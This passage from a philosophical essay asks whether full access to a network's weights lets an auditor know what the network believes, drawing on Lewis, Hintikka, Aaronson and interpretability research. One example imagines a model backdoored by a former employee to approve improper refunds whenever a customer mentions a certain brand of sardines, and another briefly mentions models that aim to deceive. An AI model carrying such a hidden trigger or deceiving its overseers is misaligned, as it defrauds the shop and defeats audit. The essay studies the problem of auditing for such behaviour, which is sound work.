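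In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) uses prime numbers to illustrate the difference between computing and knowing. The largest known prime at the time was $2^{43112609} - 1$. "The first prime larger than that" also picks out exactly one number, and we could write a program certain to find it, yet nobody would have called it a known prime. According to Aaronson, this is because we have an efficient method for writing out the digits of the first number, while he knew of no similarly efficient method that provably finds the second. He thinks much of what we call knowledge, such as knowing Spanish or the rules of bridge, consists of having a method that answers a whole family of questions in a reasonable time.

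By this standard, the auditor does know how the network would reply to any particular prompt, because a run takes seconds. It is much harder for her to work out which prompts would get a refund without a receipt. Aaronson borrows a similar example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Most people can quickly confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591 but would struggle to find the prime factors of 1591, although the two answers contain the same information. Similarly, the auditor can easily check a suspicious prompt that someone gives her but may have no practical way of finding it herself.

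### Logical omniscience

The standard formal theory of knowledge leaves no room for such differences. In 1962 the Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka analysed knowledge in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. On this analysis, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* explains, an agent $a$ knows $\varphi$ when $\varphi$ is true in every world that $a$ considers possible given her current information. If $W_a$ is the set of those worlds, then

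$$K_a\varphi \text{ if and only if } \varphi \text{ is true at every } w \in W_a.$$

Suppose that $a$ knows $\varphi$, and that $\varphi$ entails $\psi$. Then $\varphi$ is true at every world in $W_a$, and $\psi$ is true wherever $\varphi$ is, so $\psi$ is true at every world in $W_a$ and $a$ knows $\psi$. The definition does not depend on time, memory or intelligence, so the result holds for everyone. Philosophers call an agent who knows all the consequences of what she knows logically omniscient. Such an agent would only have to learn the rules of chess to know whether White can force a win. If she knew a network's weights and the rules of arithmetic, she would know its reply to every possible prompt.

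Lewis's interpreter needs something close to this. Even with the counterfactual facts in P, the interpreter has to recognize which possible sets of attitudes and meanings best fit the constraining principles. Lewis could stipulate this ability, but premise 3 applies the same idealization to people who have to find things out.

In *Impossible possible worlds vindicated*, Hintikka (1989) grants that people are obviously not logically omniscient, and that this seems to be a grave objection to his analysis. He responded by admitting some impossible worlds, whose contradictions are too well hidden for the agent to notice. Someone who has never tried to factor 1591 could then consider a world in which it is prime. In *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, Jago (2006) argues that this response and another of Hintikka's fail. Jago thinks a third response, by Max Cresswell, does better,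 but that once repaired it turns knowledge into a relation to sentences, which many defenders of possible worlds wanted to avoid.

Stalnaker's solution was to divide a person's beliefs into separate compartments. Each compartment contains all the consequences of the beliefs in it, but the person may never combine beliefs from different compartments. This describes well an audit team in which one member understands an early layer of a network, another understands a later one, and they have not talked. It explains less well why someone who knows all the weights might not know what follows from them, since a compartment containing the weights and the rules of arithmetic would also contain every reply. But nobody holds 70 billion numbers in her mind. The auditor has the weights only in the sense that she has the unread log, so strictly speaking she does not even know the facts from which the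 replies follow.

Theories of credence face the same difficulty. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that standard Bayesianism treats all of an agent's information as instantly accessible. He would like a more realistic model that makes no assumptions about how the agent stores information, but he is not sure one exists. Aaronson does not think complexity theory has come close to solving the problem either. Philosophers agree that no actual knower is logically omniscient, but they disagree about how to describe knowers who are not.

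### How many prompts there are

The auditor might try to make up for her lack of omniscience by running the network on everything. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the number of different prompts exactly 100 tokens long is

$$100{,}000^{100} = (10^5)^{100} = 10^{500}.$$

A billion computers, each testing a billion prompts a second since the Big Bang, would by now have tested about $4 \times 10^{35}$. Most of the $10^{500}$ possible prompts are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens could sensibly come next at each position, there would still be $10^{100}$ sensible prompts. A prompt of 100 tokens is only a paragraph, and many models accept prompts thousands of times longer.

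P would contain all of these results, which for a network amount to a table with one row for each prompt. Aaronson imagines a similar table for a different purpose. It lists every possible history of a conversation between two people, up to some generous maximum length, along with what one of them would do next. Because the table is finite, a computer could in principle imitate that person by looking up each reply, but the table would be much too large to fit inside the observable universe. A weights file can replace such a table and is far smaller, but the auditor has to compute every row she wants to read.

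She can also test the model on 3,000 requests chosen at random from those that customers typically make. If it never approves an improper refund, she can be about 95% confident that it would approve one in fewer than one in a thousand typical requests. That may be enough for the shop. But if a former employee trained the model to approve any refund when the customer mentions a certain brand of sardines, her sample will almost certainly not include a request that mentions it.

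### Structure instead of enumeration

Mathematicians can prove facts about infinitely many numbers without checking each one. For example, the sum of two odd numbers is always even, because $(2a+1) + (2b+1) = 2(a+b+1)$. An auditor could hope to learn about all $10^{500}$ prompts in the same way.

She can for some facts about a network. Since attention never draws on later positions, changing the hundredth token of a prompt cannot affect the activations at the first ninety-nine. We know this for every prompt without running the model. The software around a model can provide similar guarantees. If an ordinary program issues the shop's refunds and rejects any request without a valid receipt number, a few lines of code show that the sardine customer will never be paid, whatever the model writes. But we learn little from either fact about what the model believes.

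Aaronson says that to benefit from this kind of shortcut, a person must have a quick method for some more general type of question and recognize that her question is of that type. For example, people find it hard to tell whether a large number is composite (has factors other than 1 and itself), but anyone who notices that 432,150 ends in 0 knows at once that it is. A young child can have such a method without being able to state it. She will not try to make a stack of books taller by rearranging them, though she has never heard that addition is commutative.

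With a network, researchers first have to find the right generalizations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that researchers do not understand networks despite having complete access to them. The variables that matter in a network's computation are usually not individual neurons or weights, so researchers have to posit them and test for them, much as physicists did with subatomic particles. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think of understanding as a kind of compression, in which a short explanation lets us reproduce or predict many observations. But compression alone is not enough for understanding, since a zip file is shorter than the original and not necessarily easier to understand.

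We have some reason to expect that good explanations exist. A network that gives sensible answers to prompts nobody has written before must be using regularities, because it does not have nearly enough room to store each answer separately. But people may not be able to grasp those regularities. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that we can understand the general algorithms networks learn. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, and think their field cannot succeed without it.

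A defender of the argument from full access could reply that we attribute beliefs to people without surveying everything they might do. If Anna believes the shop closes at six, we expect her to hurry at half past five, to leave later if her watch is slow, and to tell a friend not to bother coming at seven. We never list these situations, because the belief is the generalization that covers them. This is a good reply to the claim that an auditor must know all $10^{500}$ results. But we are confident about Anna partly because we have met many people, and people hurrying to a shop rarely behave quite differently when someone mentions an unrelated word. With a network, the auditor has to find out how far the pattern extends, and she may be looking for the exceptions.

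### Computations that need not end

The auditor could answer every question so far about a single prompt by waiting. But waiting does not remove the limit that Chalmers draws from the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936.

Suppose a program, H, could tell for every program and input whether the program would eventually stop. We could then write another program, D, that takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program would stop when given its own text as input. D runs forever if H's output is "stops", and stops if H's output is "runs forever". When D is given its own text, H's output about D is therefore wrong either way, so H cannot exist. Chalmers adds that the same limit applies to us, at least if we are algorithmic.

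The limit can apply to an agent that repeatedly calls a model, writes notes to itself and runs its own code, because such an agent need not stop. It does not apply to a forward pass, which goes through a fixed number of layers, or to a chatbot whose operator cuts off every reply after 4,000 tokens. Suppose an agent's operator asks it to look for an odd perfect number, an odd number equal to the sum of its smaller divisors, and to send an email when it finds one. The agent writes a correct program that tries the odd numbers in turn. If it has unlimited time and memory, it will send the email if and only if such a number exists. Mathematicians have worked on that question for centuries, and knowing the agent's weights does not help answer it.

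In practice, this limit matters less than the number of prompts. Turing's theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but we can easily tell that many particular programs will stop. Real computers also have finite memory, so one cut off from outside input and random numbers must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever. An observer could in principle wait to see which happens, although a single gigabyte of memory has far more than $10^{500}$ possible states. Chalmers also notes that the halting problem limits interpretation only if a system's attitudes sometimes depend on whether it halts. The agent in the example seems to want to find an odd perfect number whether or not there is one.

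A complete thought log could be endless for a simpler reason. If a system believes that Paris is the capital of France, then arguably it also believes that Paris is the capital of France or the moon is made of cheese, and so on. Chalmers suggests logging only active judgements, or searching on request for attitudes that meet some criterion. The second option would let the auditor compute answers when she asks for them, but she would still have to know what to ask.

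### A worm and a microprocessor

In 1986, John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published a map of the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* and the connections between them. Decades later, nobody can predict everything the worm will do from the map. However, the map did not show how strong most connections were, or whether they excited or inhibited the next neuron. In 2023, Francesco Randi and colleagues published the results of stimulating neurons in the worm's head one at a time while recording from others. Signals often travelled differently from what biologists would expect from the anatomy, partly because some are carried by chemicals that drift between neurons outside the wiring. A weights file includes the strength and sign of every connection, and a neural network has no such chemicals. The worm is therefore mainly an example of missing facts, which is a problem for premise 2,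 rather than of complete data failing to bring understanding, as people often suggest.

A 1970s microprocessor is a better test of premise 3. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I, using a simulation that other researchers had reconstructed from photographs of its circuits. They could record the state of all 3,510 transistors and the voltage on every wire, and could change anything in the simulation. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours, and simulated ten seconds of each. Then they tested whether standard neuroscience methods would recover what any electrical engineering student learns about how such a chip works.

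First they disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still produced its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while 186 others were each necessary for only one game. The transistors form simple components, such as circuits for adding, which the games happen to use differently, so it would be a mistake to conclude that a transistor needed only for Donkey Kong is specialized for that game.

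The other methods gave similarly tempting results. The activity of some transistors varied strongly with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although Jonas and Kording knew that these transistors had no direct role in setting it. Average activity in different regions of the chip showed rhythms like those in brains, but these were by-products of the computation. A statistical test for which parts influence which found some real connections and missed others. When the researchers reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying patterns, some closely matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. These matches were real, but they did not explain how the chip processes information.

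The experiment shows that complete data and free intervention are not enough if the methods are poor. The chip can be understood, and engineers understand it very well. Jonas and Kording thought they would have done better with experiments that isolated one computation at a time, or with a theory that led them to look for adders. An auditor can isolate computations more easily than they could, because she can give a network any prompt, while they only watched games start up. In other ways her task is harder. People designed the chip in separate parts with known purposes, but nobody designed the inner workings of a trained network. The network may also have tens of millions of times as many weights as the chip has transistors, and she has no right answer to compare her results with, as Jonas and Kording did.

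*A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) defines reverse engineering as faithful summarization, so someone who only stores a simulation of the whole system has not reverse-engineered it. By that standard, having a copy of a network's weights does not count as understanding the network, however accurately the copy runs.

Researchers have met the standard for some very small networks. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer did addition modulo 113, where numbers wrap around after 112 like hours on a clock. The network represented the numbers as rotations around a circle and combined the rotations. This explanation covers all 12,769 possible sums, and the researchers could check it against every one. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) says that for such simple mathematical tasks, researchers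 already know algorithms that would solve the problem and can look for parts of them inside the network. For more complex abilities, researchers first have to come up with a candidate algorithm. An auditor looking for beliefs first has to decide what would count as one.

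## The principles that lead from physical facts to beliefs

Suppose an auditor finds a number inside a network that rises whenever a prompt mentions dark clouds. She can record it, change it and see what happens to the output. But nothing in the weights file shows whether the number is a belief that it will rain, a dislike of rain, or neither. Besides the physical facts, P, Lewis gave his interpreter rules for settling such questions. Premise 4 of the argument from full access is that we have those rules too.

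We know the principles for interpreting other people much as we know the grammar of our native language. Elliott makes this comparison, and quotes a letter in which Lewis wrote that an ordinary person need only recognize the principles "when and if someone else formulated them". That is enough for getting along with Karl, but the auditor needs someone to write the principles down, because nobody grew up interpreting lists of activations.

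### Fit and humanity

Lewis made his most explicit attempt to state the principles in "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983), where he divided them into principles of fit and principles of humanity. Both kinds govern how we assign contents, such as "it will rain", to inner states. Lewis compared contents to the numbers we use for temperatures. We use numbers because the relations between them match the relations between temperatures, not because air at 20 degrees contains the number 20. Similarly, we label one of Karl's states "believes it will rain" to keep track of what causes it and what it causes.

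Principles of fit connect these labels to causal roles. If a state is an intention to raise one's hand, it should typically make the hand go up. If round things before the eyes typically cause a state, that state is a good candidate for the visual experience of something round. For beliefs and desires, Lewis gave a simplified principle based on decision theory. Let $Cr$ be the credences Karl starts with before he has any evidence, and let $u$ be his basic values. For any course of evidence $e$, let $b_e$ be what he would do after receiving it. Then $Cr$ and $u$ fit Karl if and only if, for every $e$ and every alternative $b$ open to him,

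$$\sum_w Cr(w \mid b_e, e)\,u(w) \;\ge\; \sum_w Cr(w \mid b, e)\,u(w).$$

Whatever Karl might learn, he would then do something that ranks, by his updated credences and his values, at least as high as anything else he could do.

The condition covers evidence that Karl never receives. In Elliott's example, Karl fears clowns because he is disposed to run away from red noses and silly shoes, and he fears them even if the circus never comes to town. Full access helps here because the auditor can give a network inputs it would not otherwise receive, whenever she likes.

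Lewis called the formula oversimplified. It leaves out intentions and changes in basic values, and it describes someone more rational than any actual person. He thought common sense credits people only with "a modicum of rationality", so the best interpretation of Karl may not be the one that portrays him as most rational.

Lewis also expected the principles of fit to leave the contents of Karl's attitudes badly underdetermined, so he added the principles of humanity to choose among the remaining interpretations. These favour attitudes that we would find reasonable in someone who had lived Karl's life. They limit his basic desires (a basic craving for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible) and the hypotheses he finds plausible before he has evidence. The contents of his attitudes should also be fairly natural, so we shouldn't interpret Karl as expecting emeralds to be "grue", which philosophers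 define as something like green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise.

### Two readings of an umbrella

Karl carries an umbrella this morning. Here are two interpretations of why he does, with utilities that measure how much he minds each outcome.

| | Reading A | Reading B |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in rain | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Carrying an umbrella, if it rains | −1 | −4 |
| Carrying an umbrella, if it stays dry | −1 | −0.25 |
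| Not carrying one, if it rains | −5 | −20 |
| Not carrying one, if it stays dry | 0 | 0 |

Assume that carrying an umbrella has no effect on the weather. On Reading A, the expected utilities are

$$\text{carrying: } 0.8(-1) + 0.2(-1) = -1, \qquad \text{not carrying: } 0.8(-5) + 0.2(0) = -4.$$

On Reading B, they are

$$\text{carrying: } 0.2(-4) + 0.8(-0.25) = -1, \qquad \text{not carrying: } 0.2(-20) + 0.8(0) = -4.$$

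Both readings therefore explain the umbrella equally well, although on Reading A Karl expects rain and on Reading B he expects a dry day but hates getting wet. The difference matters for judging whether Karl is misinformed. If it rains on only a fifth of mornings like this one, he is badly wrong about the weather on Reading A and exactly right on Reading B.

We might hope to separate the readings by giving Karl more evidence. If $s$ is the state of the weather, the expected utility of an option $b$ after evidence $e$ is

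$$EU(b \mid e) = \frac{\sum_s Cr(s)\,u(s,b)\,Cr(e \mid s)}{Cr(e)}.$$

The products $Cr(s)\,u(s,b)$ are the same on both readings: −0.8 and −0.2 for carrying, −4 and 0 for not carrying. Suppose the readings also give the same values for $Cr(e \mid s)$, how likely the evidence is in each kind of weather. Then the numerator is the same on both. The denominator differs between readings, but within each reading it is positive and the same for both options, so the two readings always rank the options alike.

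Suppose Karl hears a forecast of dry weather. Such forecasts come before 5% of wet days and 95% of dry ones. On Reading A, his credence in rain falls to about 0.17, and leaving the umbrella at home scores −0.87, against −1 for carrying it. On Reading B, his credence falls to about 0.01, and leaving it scores −0.26, against −0.30 for carrying it. He leaves it at home on both readings because that option has the higher score.

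Offering him a bet won't help either. Suppose he would rather have a pound if it rains than a pound if it stays dry. On Reading A, he prefers this because he thinks rain is more likely. A defender of Reading B can reply that a pound is worth 4 to him in the rain and 0.25 in dry weather, which gives the same products as before, 0.8 and 0.2.

But on Reading B, Karl has to value a pound sixteen times as much in the rain, and nothing we know about his life explains this, so the principles of humanity count heavily against that reading. They would count against it even more if Karl had grown up with reliable forecasts and had just heard one that gave an 80% chance of rain.

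*Radical interpretation and decision theory* (Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, 2021) shows that the problem in the umbrella example arises more generally in Jeffrey's version of decision theory. In the paper's example, Karla considers two propositions: that it will snow in London and she will have a successful career, and that it will snow in Copenhagen and she will have a successful career. On one interpretation, her credences in these are 0.3 and 0.25, and her utilities are 1 and 2. On another, her credences are 0.45 and 0.5, and her utilities are 2/3 and 1. On both, credence times utility is 0.3 for the London proposition and 0.5 for the Copenhagen one, and she prefers the Copenhagen one. But she thinks the London proposition is more likely on the first interpretation and the Copenhagen one is more likely on the second. As long as her utilities are bounded, we can adjust the rest of her attitudes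 to match, so that we couldn't tell from any of her preferences which interpretation is right.

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson examined several ways to repair the theory and found none that would suit a radical interpreter. Leonard Savage's theory yields unique credences, but only for people with preferences about impossible acts, such as one that has the same consequence whether a meteorite wipes out humanity or humanity survives another 200,000 years. James Joyce adds facts about which propositions a person finds more likely, but the interpreter is trying to discover those facts. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson conclude that interpretation based on existing decision theories fails.

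Elliott replies that this was never Lewis's theory. Lewis knew that preferences alone do not determine beliefs, so he added constraints on evidence and reasonableness. This is a good defence of Lewis, but it means his theory relies heavily on the principles of humanity to determine beliefs, and he said even less about those principles than about fit.

### Looking for the credence inside

Lewis's interpreter could also examine Karl's inner states. Suppose a network makes the umbrella decision, and the auditor finds two activations that the network multiplies together. One is at 0.8, and it rises with dark clouds and falls with good forecasts. The other is at −5, and it doesn't change with the forecast but moves towards zero if the prompt mentions a raincoat. These appear to be the credence and the utility, so Reading A seems right.

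Rejecting this conclusion would be odd in practice, but the conclusion depends on a principle the auditor did not find in the network.

A defender of Reading B could still say that 0.8 is the network's probability of rain multiplied by the importance it gives to rain, since 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 and 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. To reject this, the auditor needs a rule such as "prefer the interpretation whose quantities match separate parts of the computation". This rule favours Reading A here because the factors 4 and 0.25 appear nowhere in the network, but it would favour Reading B in a network that stored 0.2 and 4 separately.

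The rule is sensible, but it won't always give an answer. A network could store only the four products and add them up, so no part of it would correspond to a credence in rain. Another might store the natural logarithm of the odds, which is about 1.39 for a credence of 0.8. A language model might contain one quantity that tracks how likely rain is and another that tracks how likely the user thinks it is, and both would rise when the user mentions dark clouds.

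Lewis did not endorse any such rule. He preferred to assign content to a person's whole system of beliefs and desires, and wrote in a letter that folk psychology "gives no good guidance" on how the system splits into smaller states. Other interpretationists require more structure. The philosopher Robert Williams, for example, holds that a creature has beliefs only if they correspond one to one with distinct inner states that link its experiences to its behaviour.

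Pautz (2021), in *Varieties of Interpretationism about Belief and Desire*, objects that Williams's account makes beliefs depend too much on hidden facts. Suppose that people think in an inner language, and that for ten seconds your inner terms for red and green swap places throughout your mind. Your experiences stay the same, and so do your dispositions to speak and act. Williams's account might imply that during the swap you had wildly mistaken beliefs about the colours things appear to have, which Pautz finds implausible. He also imagines a twin of an early human who has the same experiences and dispositions, but has a connectionist network in place of the distinct inner states. Pautz thinks the twin would obviously have beliefs too.

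If Pautz is right, the auditor's two activations may explain how the network makes its decision without determining what it believes. But his examples don't transfer easily to AI, because he holds conscious experience fixed in each and gives it a large role in determining what someone believes. On his view, an unconscious robot that acted just like a person would have no beliefs. An auditor who accepts this has to find out whether the network is conscious before she can interpret it, and we have no agreed principle for deciding that either.

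### When complete data fit several explanations

Machine learning researchers have met the same difficulty in trying to infer what people want. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) assume that an observer already knows a person's policy $\pi$, which gives the person's action in every situation, and so can predict everything the person will do. The observer must then divide $\pi$ into a reward function $R$, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner $p$, which turns rewards into behaviour, so that $p(R) = \pi$.

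Any reward function will work with some planner, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce $\pi$. Armstrong and Mindermann describe other strange pairs that fit perfectly. In one, the person gets a reward of 1 for whatever they actually do and 0 for anything else, and plans only one step ahead. Another comes from reversing both parts of any pair that works, so that the person has exactly the opposite preferences and is exactly wrong about how to satisfy them.

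Lewis's principles immediately exclude some of these pairs. Rationalization requires Karl to do roughly what his attitudes recommend, so he can't ignore his desires or always act against them. But it allows the pair in which he values each of his movements for its own sake, since he then always does exactly what he wants. Only the principles of humanity rule out that pair, by excluding basic desires such as the desire to scratch one's left ear at 9.14.

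Armstrong and Mindermann considered only behaviour, so an auditor with full access has more evidence. If a chess program searches through future positions, she can see that it isn't simply rewarding itself for each move. Yet even a full record of the search doesn't rule out the reversed pair. Instead of saying the program gives a position a value of +9 and picks the highest, we could say it gives the position a badness of +9 and picks the worst. We need Rationalization to choose between these descriptions, and we can't derive that principle from the program's arithmetic.

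Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether complete access to a network's internals leads to a unique explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every candidate explanation of the kinds they considered.

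The researchers first looked for circuits, parts of the network that could do the whole task alone, and found 85 that did it perfectly. They also found 25 distinct ways to interpret neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the activations. Then they tested two algorithms. One computes "A or B" and "not both", and checks whether both are true. The other computes "A without B" and "B without A", and checks whether either is true. For each algorithm, the researchers replaced activations from one input with activations from another, made the matching change in the algorithm, and checked whether the outputs still agreed. Both algorithms passed every test, and there were 159 perfect ways to map them onto the network.

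An auditor might want to know whether this network ever registers that at least one input is on. Under one algorithm it does, under the other it doesn't, and the tests do not favour either. Even successes such as the explanation of addition modulo 113 may therefore not be unique, because checking an explanation against every possible input does not rule out others that would also pass. Méloux and colleagues discuss whether we need a unique explanation. If we only want to predict and control the network, several may do. But if there is a fact about what the network thinks, two explanations that ascribe incompatible judgements to it cannot both be right.

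The tests become weaker still if we allow any way of decoding the activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, considered alignment maps, which translate a network's activations into new variables that researchers can match with the steps of an algorithm. They proved that if these maps can be as complicated as we like, we can match any algorithm for a task with any network that performs it. The proof makes five assumptions:

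- the possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are;
- every layer keeps enough information to distinguish every input;
- for each possible output, every layer has some activations that would produce it;
- the network has enough room for the algorithm's steps in the right order;
- the network performs the task correctly.

Sutter and colleagues think these hold at least approximately for many real networks, and in their experiments they could often do without the last one. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm identifies who is giving in the second sentence, then outputs the other person's name. The researchers tried to match it with language models whose weights were still random, so the models could not do the task. With a flexible enough map, the match was perfect,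 even on sentences they had not used to train the map.

The map was itself a neural network, so it could perform much of the computation that the language model could not. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs, so a search for an algorithm inside a network can still fail. In another experiment, the match with one algorithm stayed at around 50% with every kind of map, apparently because the maps were not powerful enough. But an auditor who finds a match has to know how flexible the map was before she can conclude anything about the network.

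### Simplicity, naturalness and the missing constraint

Researchers usually limit that freedom by allowing only linear maps, such as rotations, because they hypothesize that networks store information along directions in the space of activations. With linear maps, Sutter and colleagues got a near-perfect match on the mango sentences only for the fully trained model. As training went on, simpler maps also became enough for a good match. This suggests that the simplicity of the map needed reflects something about what a network has learned. However, there is strong evidence that networks store some information non-linearly, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept for a better match.

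Armstrong and Mindermann show that simplicity can also mislead. They measured the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest program that produces them. In any reasonable programming language, their strange pairs are among the simplest that fit a person's policy, because a short program can construct them from the policy itself. Reversing a pair adds almost nothing to its length, so we cannot use simplicity to distinguish a person's preferences from their exact opposites. By contrast, a realistic account of human irrationality has to include details such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann's claim that such an account is much longer than the strange pairs is only a conjecture, but a plausible one. They also point out that people often agree about each other's motives, so we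 must share some "normative assumptions" that we did not learn from observation alone.

We need an assumption that restricts how a network encodes information, as a linear map does, and Lewis's naturalness does not do this. Lewis was explicit that his constraint concerned the content of an attitude, not the thinker or the channels between the thinker and the content. It therefore counts against interpreting a network as believing that emeralds are grue, but not against a very complicated decoding on which the network believes that they are green.

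The source of the preference for natural interpretations is also in doubt. Pautz asks why a person's inner term "plus" refers to addition rather than to a function that differs only for a few numbers too large for the person to compute. The same question arises for a language model that adds correctly whenever the numbers fit into its prompt, since even a complete table of its replies would be consistent with both functions. We could choose addition because it is more natural, but Pautz doubts that Williams can derive this preference from the idea that the best interpretation makes a thinker most reasonable. Elliott thinks naturalness was never especially important to Lewis, and treats it as one principle of humanity among several.

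When all the known constraints leave a tie, Lewis falls back on his credo that two perfect but conflicting solutions would only show that we had missed a constraint. This belief about Karl is coherent, and no example of a tie could refute it. For the same reason, it doesn't help the auditor choose between two interpretations of a network that fit equally well, because it implies that another constraint exists without identifying it. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson add that if Karla really believes one thing and not the other, an interpreter who can't tell which has failed. Lewis would agree that the interpreter has failed, since his claim was about what determines Karla's beliefs.

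### Human principles and a life spent reading

Lewis's common-sense principles are about people, and Elliott has no doubt that Lewis would have allowed Martians to have different basic desires. For a language model, we have to decide how much of the human version of these principles to keep.

The rule that we should ascribe whatever beliefs are reasonable given a subject's life is hard to apply to a neural network. A network trained on five trillion words has processed more text than a person could read in 38,000 years at 250 words a minute without sleeping, but if it was trained only on text, it has never seen rain. It is hard to know what anyone with such a history ought to believe, or even what the network's evidence is. If the training text includes the sentence "It rained in Leeds on Tuesday", we could count the rain as part of the evidence, as we might if a trustworthy friend told Karl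 about it, or we could count only the fact that someone wrote the sentence. A reasonable reader would form beliefs about the weather in the first case and perhaps only about what people write in the second. The first option is difficult because the training text also includes novels and lies, while the second might leave the network with hardly any beliefs about the world outside texts.

The principles of fit need adjusting as well. Under Lewis's rule, an experience of something round is a state that round things before the eyes typically cause. In a model that only reads, the nearest equivalent is a state that the word "round" typically causes, which by that rule would be an experience of the word. But Elliott stresses that an experience's effects matter too. If the state leads the model to conclude that the object will roll, it plays part of the role of learning that something is round.

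Desires are even harder to attribute. We reject a basic craving for mud in Karl because people don't have such cravings, but a base model will continue a story told by a narrator who does. Developers trained the model to predict the next word, but that doesn't show that doing so is its only basic desire. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) points out that the goal for which a process selects a system does not tell us how the system achieves it. For example, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, and one result was creatures that track the truth about many things.

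Common sense may have no answer to some of these questions. Language models are a strange case, and folk psychology is vague about strange cases. Elliott quotes Lewis's explanation for this vagueness, which is that it would not be worth solving "countless problems in advance when most of them will never arise".

### Four standards for a network's beliefs

Herrmann and Levinstein propose new standards for attributing beliefs to language models instead of completing Lewis's list. They argue that the usual methods for measuring human beliefs work badly here. We can offer a model a bet, but it can't collect the money and may not want it. They add that models lack our evolutionary and cultural history and, as of 2024, did little except produce text. That last point is weaker for agents that run code and break into other companies' systems, but these agents' choices still don't solve the umbrella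 problem. Because we have what Herrmann and Levinstein call "perfect low-level access" to models, they recommend looking for an internal representation of truth, a way that a model marks sentences as true or false and uses the marks to decide what to write.

Such a representation counts as belief-like to the extent that it meets four standards.

Accuracy requires that what we decode from a model is mostly true on subjects where we know the answers and expect the model to know them too, because true beliefs should help explain why the model does well. Herrmann and Levinstein see a close connection with Charity, though Lewis's version requires reasonable beliefs rather than true ones. They admit that reasonableness may be more philosophically appealing, since a developer could train a model on lies and give it false but justified beliefs. They chose accuracy because it is much easier to test,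 and it is hard to say which falsehoods a model ought to believe after reading most of the good text on the internet.

Coherence requires the decoded beliefs to be nearly consistent, or the decoded credences to nearly obey the laws of probability. Neither should change when we rephrase a sentence, so a model that believes the cup is to the right of the dog should also believe the dog is to the left of the cup. The decoding method must also work for combinations of sentences. We can test coherence even when we don't know the truth. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model should be confident that it is either even or odd.

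Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work across subjects. If a method works for the sizes of numbers but not for the locations of cities, it has not found a general representation of truth. Without uniformity, we could not extend the method from questions we can check to questions we can't, such as what a model thinks about free will.

To meet the use requirement, a model must rely on the representation in the way that a believer relies on beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple on a walk in the rain. It picks the umbrella. We then alter its activations so that they represent "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, and ask again. If it now picks the newspaper, we have some evidence that it was using the representation as a belief. The test is harder to apply in general, because the effect of a belief depends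 on the model's aims. A model that aims to deceive us also benefits from true beliefs, but it will write different things from an honest one.

Each standard excludes candidates that the others let through. A representation of what most Westerners believe could be both coherent and accurate on settled questions. To distinguish it from a representation of what is true, the auditor would have to find questions on which most Westerners are wrong. The section "What looking inside has added in practice" covers how well probes have done at this. The standards also help with the umbrella example. If it rains on about 80% of the occasions when the network's cloud-sensitive activation is at 0.8, and the network uses that activation in many different decisions, we have good reason to treat the activation as a credence in rain.

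But they assume that the network is mostly right. If it rains on only 20% of those occasions, the accuracy requirement counts against treating the activation as a credence, although the network might simply be wrong about rain. Herrmann and Levinstein intend to establish a method on true beliefs, then extend it to false ones. That extension depends on uniformity, which they call a pragmatic requirement, one that makes a representation useful to us. They accept that a model that tracked the truth in a different way for every subject would still have beliefs in some sense, even though no single representation would meet that requirement.

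Their standards also don't specify how a model's beliefs should change during a conversation or during training, whereas Lewis's principle of fit is largely about how a subject would respond to new evidence. An auditor could test this response by adding a weather forecast to the prompt and checking whether the decoded credence in rain moves by a reasonable amount, but she would again need some idea of how much a reasonable reader should trust the forecast.

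She lacks what Chalmers calls a complete psychosemantic theory. He writes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that it isn't obvious such a theory is possible. Premise 4 is therefore not true yet. We have only a partly tacit set of principles for people and a few provisional standards for language models. Chalmers suggests that research on AI could help us develop better theories, but to test a theory on a network, we need some independent idea of what the network believes. Researchers could begin with cases in which nearly every plausible theory agrees, such as a model that answers correctly, acts on the answer and corrects itself when it gets new evidence. They could then use what they learn about its internals to revise the theory. They would have the least guidance when a model's words, actions and internal states point to different beliefs, which are the cases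 auditors most want to understand.

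## The computational cost of working out an interpretation

Even with a complete list of constraining principles and a program that scores any proposed interpretation of a network by how well it satisfies them, the auditor would still have to find the interpretation with the best score. Premise 5 is that she can do this with the time, memory and computing power that people actually have.

### Trying every interpretation

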